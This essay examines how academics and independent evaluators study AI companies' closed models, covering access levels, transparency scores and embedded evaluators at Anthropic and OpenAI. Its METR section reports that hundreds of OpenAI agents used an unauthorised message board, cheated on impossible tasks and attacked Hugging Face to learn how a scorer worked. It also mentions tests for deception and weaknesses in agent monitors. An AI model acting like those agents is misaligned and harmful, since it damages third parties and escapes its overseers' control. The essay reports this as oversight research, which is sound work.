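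Harvard's Catalyst Professors hold joint appointments with companies. Michael Brenner, a Harvard physicist and applied mathematician, says in Harvard Gazette's *‘I don’t know if this is going to turn out well.’* that his work at Google gives him a chance to influence things he could not change from a university, such as whether a language model gives out dangerous knowledge. Boaz Barak, who has the same kind of post with OpenAI, teaches AI alignment to Harvard's graduate students. The students learn from someone who works on alignment, and the company gets a professor's time and reputation.

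Brenner sees universities as judges of what is true. When an AI system produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, he spent five days checking it and was still not quite convinced. That is useful independent work, but Brenner also works at Google and acknowledges that this biases him, so he would be in a weaker position to judge one of its claims. He did not say whether Google can stop him from publishing, which would show more clearly who controls his research.

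### Philosophers and economists inside companies

AI companies also hire academics from other disciplines. Tiku reports that between May and July 2026, Google recruited the economist Alexander Imas from Chicago, and Anthropic recruited Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from Virginia. All three study how AI affects work and are on leave from their universities. At OpenAI, the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is on leave from Toronto.

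Some philosophers have left tenured posts for industry. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* announced that Ben Levinstein, a tenured specialist in decision theory, would leave the University of Illinois to stay at Anthropic. A reader noted that Lisa Miracchi Titus had earlier left a tenured job in Denver for Meta.

These hires help companies publish research that governments and businesses want. Anthropic, for example, has released data on how people use Claude. But Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI until May 2026, told Tiku that such data show little about who will lose their job. To learn that, a researcher would have to watch a firm reorganise its work around an AI agent. An economist who studies the data a company already has may therefore leave out the question that matters most to workers.

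Companies also keep control over what their researchers publish. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, but he chairs a political fund that Anthropic supports, so he is hardly an opponent of the whole industry. A former OpenAI employee similarly told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff commented mostly on how a paper would look, and that researchers therefore avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous person's account, but it shows how a review at the end of a project can affect which questions researchers choose.

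The companies see their research as a public service. Chatterji argues that publishing quickly helps governments act while they still can, and Jack Clark of Anthropic says the company's research produces better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Both could be right about the published research, but outsiders cannot know what the companies leave unpublished.

Academics who stay at universities may also have company jobs in mind. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has promised never to work for a large technology company, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working at Anthropic in the future, and that this prospect can limit what they study and recommend. He would still accept money from an AI company through a third party, because government funding has become uncertain.

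### Expert reports

Expert reports can bring disciplines and sectors together without requiring anyone to change jobs. Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads about 100 experts who summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Governments set the general task and nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report says.

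The 2025 edition has a section on bias and others on jobs, privacy and copyright. Roytburg and Miller are therefore too harsh when they criticise it for concentrating on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias and fairness. The report's contributors include Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, both well known for research on the harms of existing systems. It is one of the few places where people from both sides of the safety–ethics split have written together.

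The Singapore Consensus has a narrower purpose, which is to set priorities for AI safety research. Researchers from universities, companies and government bodies, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on them. They divided the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. The participants chose these questions together, which gave academics a say alongside the companies. But they concentrated on technical research, so the document is less useful to an economist or a sociologist than Bengio's report.

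The two documents show that people from different disciplines and sectors can agree on a list of problems, but neither document obliges a company or funder to work on them or changes how universities hire. A young economist who helps write such a report may meet computer scientists she would never otherwise have met, but she will still need articles in economics journals to get tenure.

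## Can outside researchers check models that companies keep closed?

Outside researchers can learn a lot about a closed model, but the company that owns it decides how much. Anyone with an account can ask ChatGPT or Claude questions and study the answers. Researchers who want to find out why a model behaves as it does, or whether its training encouraged bad behaviour, need material that companies share with only a few invited organisations. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI named in 2026 were specialist nonprofits and firms, and none were universities.

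### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and allows fine-tuning. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access means information about how the company made and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

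| Access | A safety question it can answer | One it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Does the model give dangerous advice on these 1,000 prompts? | Would it do so on a prompt nobody has tried? |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Why did it prefer the answer it gave? |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show? | Did the company's own training cause its bad habits? |
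| Internal states | Does the model seem to recognise that it is in a test? | Which training data taught it to recognise tests? |
| A copy of the weights | Do earlier results hold up when someone repeats them years later? | How do customers use the model? |
| Training data and company records | Did training reward deception? | How will the model behave in situations the records don't cover? |

Asking a model questions is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 ordinary conversations at random and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But a product with ten million conversations a day could still give almost 30,000 dangerous answers in that day.

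Output probabilities help when the auditor knows which answer to look for. A model's chance of writing a particular answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. If a dangerous answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, the model will write it about once in 27,000 attempts. The auditor can calculate this rate without waiting for the model to write the answer.

Casper and colleagues point out other weaknesses of black-box tests. The auditor can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A company that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which tests companies' models and would benefit from more access. But the paper's main technical point is hard to dispute, since a chat window doesn't show a model's activations.

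*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it shows how the system would behave in practice, whatever is inside. It also carries less risk than stronger access. Researchers can also fine-tune a model without having its weights, and they discovered emergent misalignment this way through OpenAI's paid service.

Companies can give outside researchers more access than a chat window allows without handing over the weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes giving researchers the least access their work requires, so that dangerous abilities don't spread. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the company's machines but cannot copy the weights. With this access, auditors could answer most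 of the technical questions in the table, though not those about training or customers.

### How much companies disclose

Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, developers offered 45 through an interface and released 80 without training code. An interface lets outsiders test a model's behaviour, but they can't examine how the company produced the model without the code and data.

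*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows how a company can earn a point by naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out. The number of pages collected does not affect this point.

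Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable. Six companies also didn't submit their own reports, so the researchers looked for the information themselves. But the new companies can't explain the whole decline. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between the two years, including OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Mistral submitted no report, so part of its drop may reflect how much effort it put into reporting.

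A company can also lose points for good reasons. The index counts whether a company discloses its five largest business customers and five largest government contracts, which it may have promised to keep confidential. It also gives a point for open weights, which some developers withhold to prevent misuse. The score is the same whether a company is protecting its customers or hiding a problem, and a company that openly describes a dangerous model could score highly.

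Companies publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them. None of the companies studied adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

### Terms of use and disappearing models

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to ask it for that help. Terms of use usually forbid such requests, and misuse detection systems can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals. The company may suspend the researcher's account, and could in principle sue.

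In 2024, Shayne Longpre and his colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for research done in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. Because criminals might pose as researchers, independent bodies such as universities would vet applicants. One measure in the transparency index is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, but a company can disclose a policy that offers them no protection.

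Companies also replace their models quickly. An academic might test a model in January and submit a paper in May. If the company has withdrawn the model by the time reviewers request another experiment, the academic can't run it, and nobody else can check the original results. A published timetable for retiring models would help academics plan, but only continued access or a copy of the weights would let others repeat the work.

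Some companies offer academics free credits to query their models, and OpenAI has recruited outside experts to look for flaws. This saves researchers money but doesn't necessarily let them see more of how the models work. Casper and colleagues reviewed such programmes in early 2024 and found that the publicly known ones offered only black-box access and limited documentation.

### Can open models stand in for closed ones?

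Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Academics can therefore use open-weight models to study abilities close to those of recent closed models, with full access to the weights and no need for permission. They may need a public computing facility to run the largest open-weight models. A developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so others can repeat the experiments later.

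Open models are good substitutes when the question is about language models in general, such as whether a method for reading activations works. They are much less useful for questions about one company's product, because two models with similar test scores may have had very different training, and one may be much more likely to deceive. Researchers also can't use an open model to learn about the filters around a closed one, or about how well a company monitors the agents its own staff use.

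Open weights also carry risks, because they give permanent access to people who want to misuse a model as well as to academics. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese company in December 2025 for releasing a strong open model without reporting any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. The article said the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that a later one might be, and that its developer could not take it back.

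### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. The agents included an unreleased model and were using OpenAI's internal systems, so no test of an open model could have explained the attack. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, to examine what the agents had done.

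In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for ways to cheat. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Outsiders could not have established this without access to the agents' private reasoning and OpenAI's records.

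OpenAI at first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The later visits were valuable because OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

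There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later complaint that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict common to all voluntary investigations. They knew their conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but another investigator might be less open about the pressure.

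Finding out why the agents were inclined to cheat would take longer. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedies would address the cause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, a group of evaluation organisations published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says evaluators should have full editorial control, and AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or tie payment to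 their findings.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

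A month later, OpenAI named four evaluators for a first phase. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The AI blogger thezvi collected the terms for all four evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it can publish |
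|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, according to OpenAI |
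| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal states during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. As thezvi notes, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

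Access to staff matters because employees know where the problems are. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. It also said no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

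Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing the arrangement. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had narrowed the assessment to one part of a model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Nightingale expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

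Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators.

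Even with limited access, outside researchers have found problems that companies had missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found more in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

Reviewing a company's own report is a weaker check. An outsider examines how the company did its assessment and whether the conclusions follow, which the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' joint body, calls "confirmation". SecureBio's work for Anthropic is an example. The reviewer can spot a bad argument but may never learn of evidence that the company left out.

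### Who pays the evaluators?

METR takes no payment from companies for this work, but it accepts free use of their models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. The rest of its support comes from donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about twice the size of the UK government's Alignment Project fund.

Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, which seems to conflict with the open letter's condition on commercial ties. OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire is also commercially awkward. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

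Nonprofits have ties to the industry too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between the evaluators, AI companies and effective altruism donors. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the forum's conflict-of-interest rules because their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

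These links give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they aren't evidence that any evaluator has changed a result. Some are hard to avoid, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. A fund that collected money from all the companies and assigned evaluators independently would stop each company from choosing its own evaluator, though evaluators might still hope for jobs at those companies.

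### The companies' case for limits

Companies worry that evaluators will leak commercially valuable details of training and compute to competitors, or reveal safety findings that would help attackers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies.

Giving outside researchers access to closed models creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A small nonprofit with access to several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target, and a university department with hundreds of visitors and students might be harder to protect.

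Security is a better reason for restricting how evaluators work than for restricting what they may ask. Companies can keep weights and transcripts on their own hardware, as Anthropic does with METR, and delay publishing details of a weakness until they have fixed it. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not prevent safety-critical evaluation. It is harder to see how security could justify stopping an evaluator from reporting that a company broke its own safety rules.

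Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

### Legal powers and the absence of universities

Governments have begun to gain some of the powers that bank regulators have. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for companies to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but doesn't define "appropriate".

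The United States relies more on disclosure and promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives outside researchers no right to test a model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would build on this and other state laws. In September, leading companies signed a White House accord that commits them to using outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

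California also sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over records that invited evaluators cannot demand, although the court might keep many of them from the public.

Universities are missing from the companies' lists of evaluators, perhaps because the work doesn't fit academic careers well. An evaluator may have to spend months on a company's premises, which is hard for a professor with classes to teach. Evaluators may also have to accept limits on what they publish, and a doctoral student can't safely base a thesis on material that a company may redact. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between employees' and outsiders' access may grow, which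 would make it harder for academics outside the companies to do safety research with the newest models.

Universities could still take part. Anthropic wants evaluators who have deep expertise and who neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially, and some academic groups would meet both conditions. A tenured professor also has less to lose from an unwelcome finding than an evaluator whose job depends on being invited back. To use that advantage, a university would have to release the professor from teaching, hire experienced staff instead of relying on students, and refuse any contract that let a company suppress the results.
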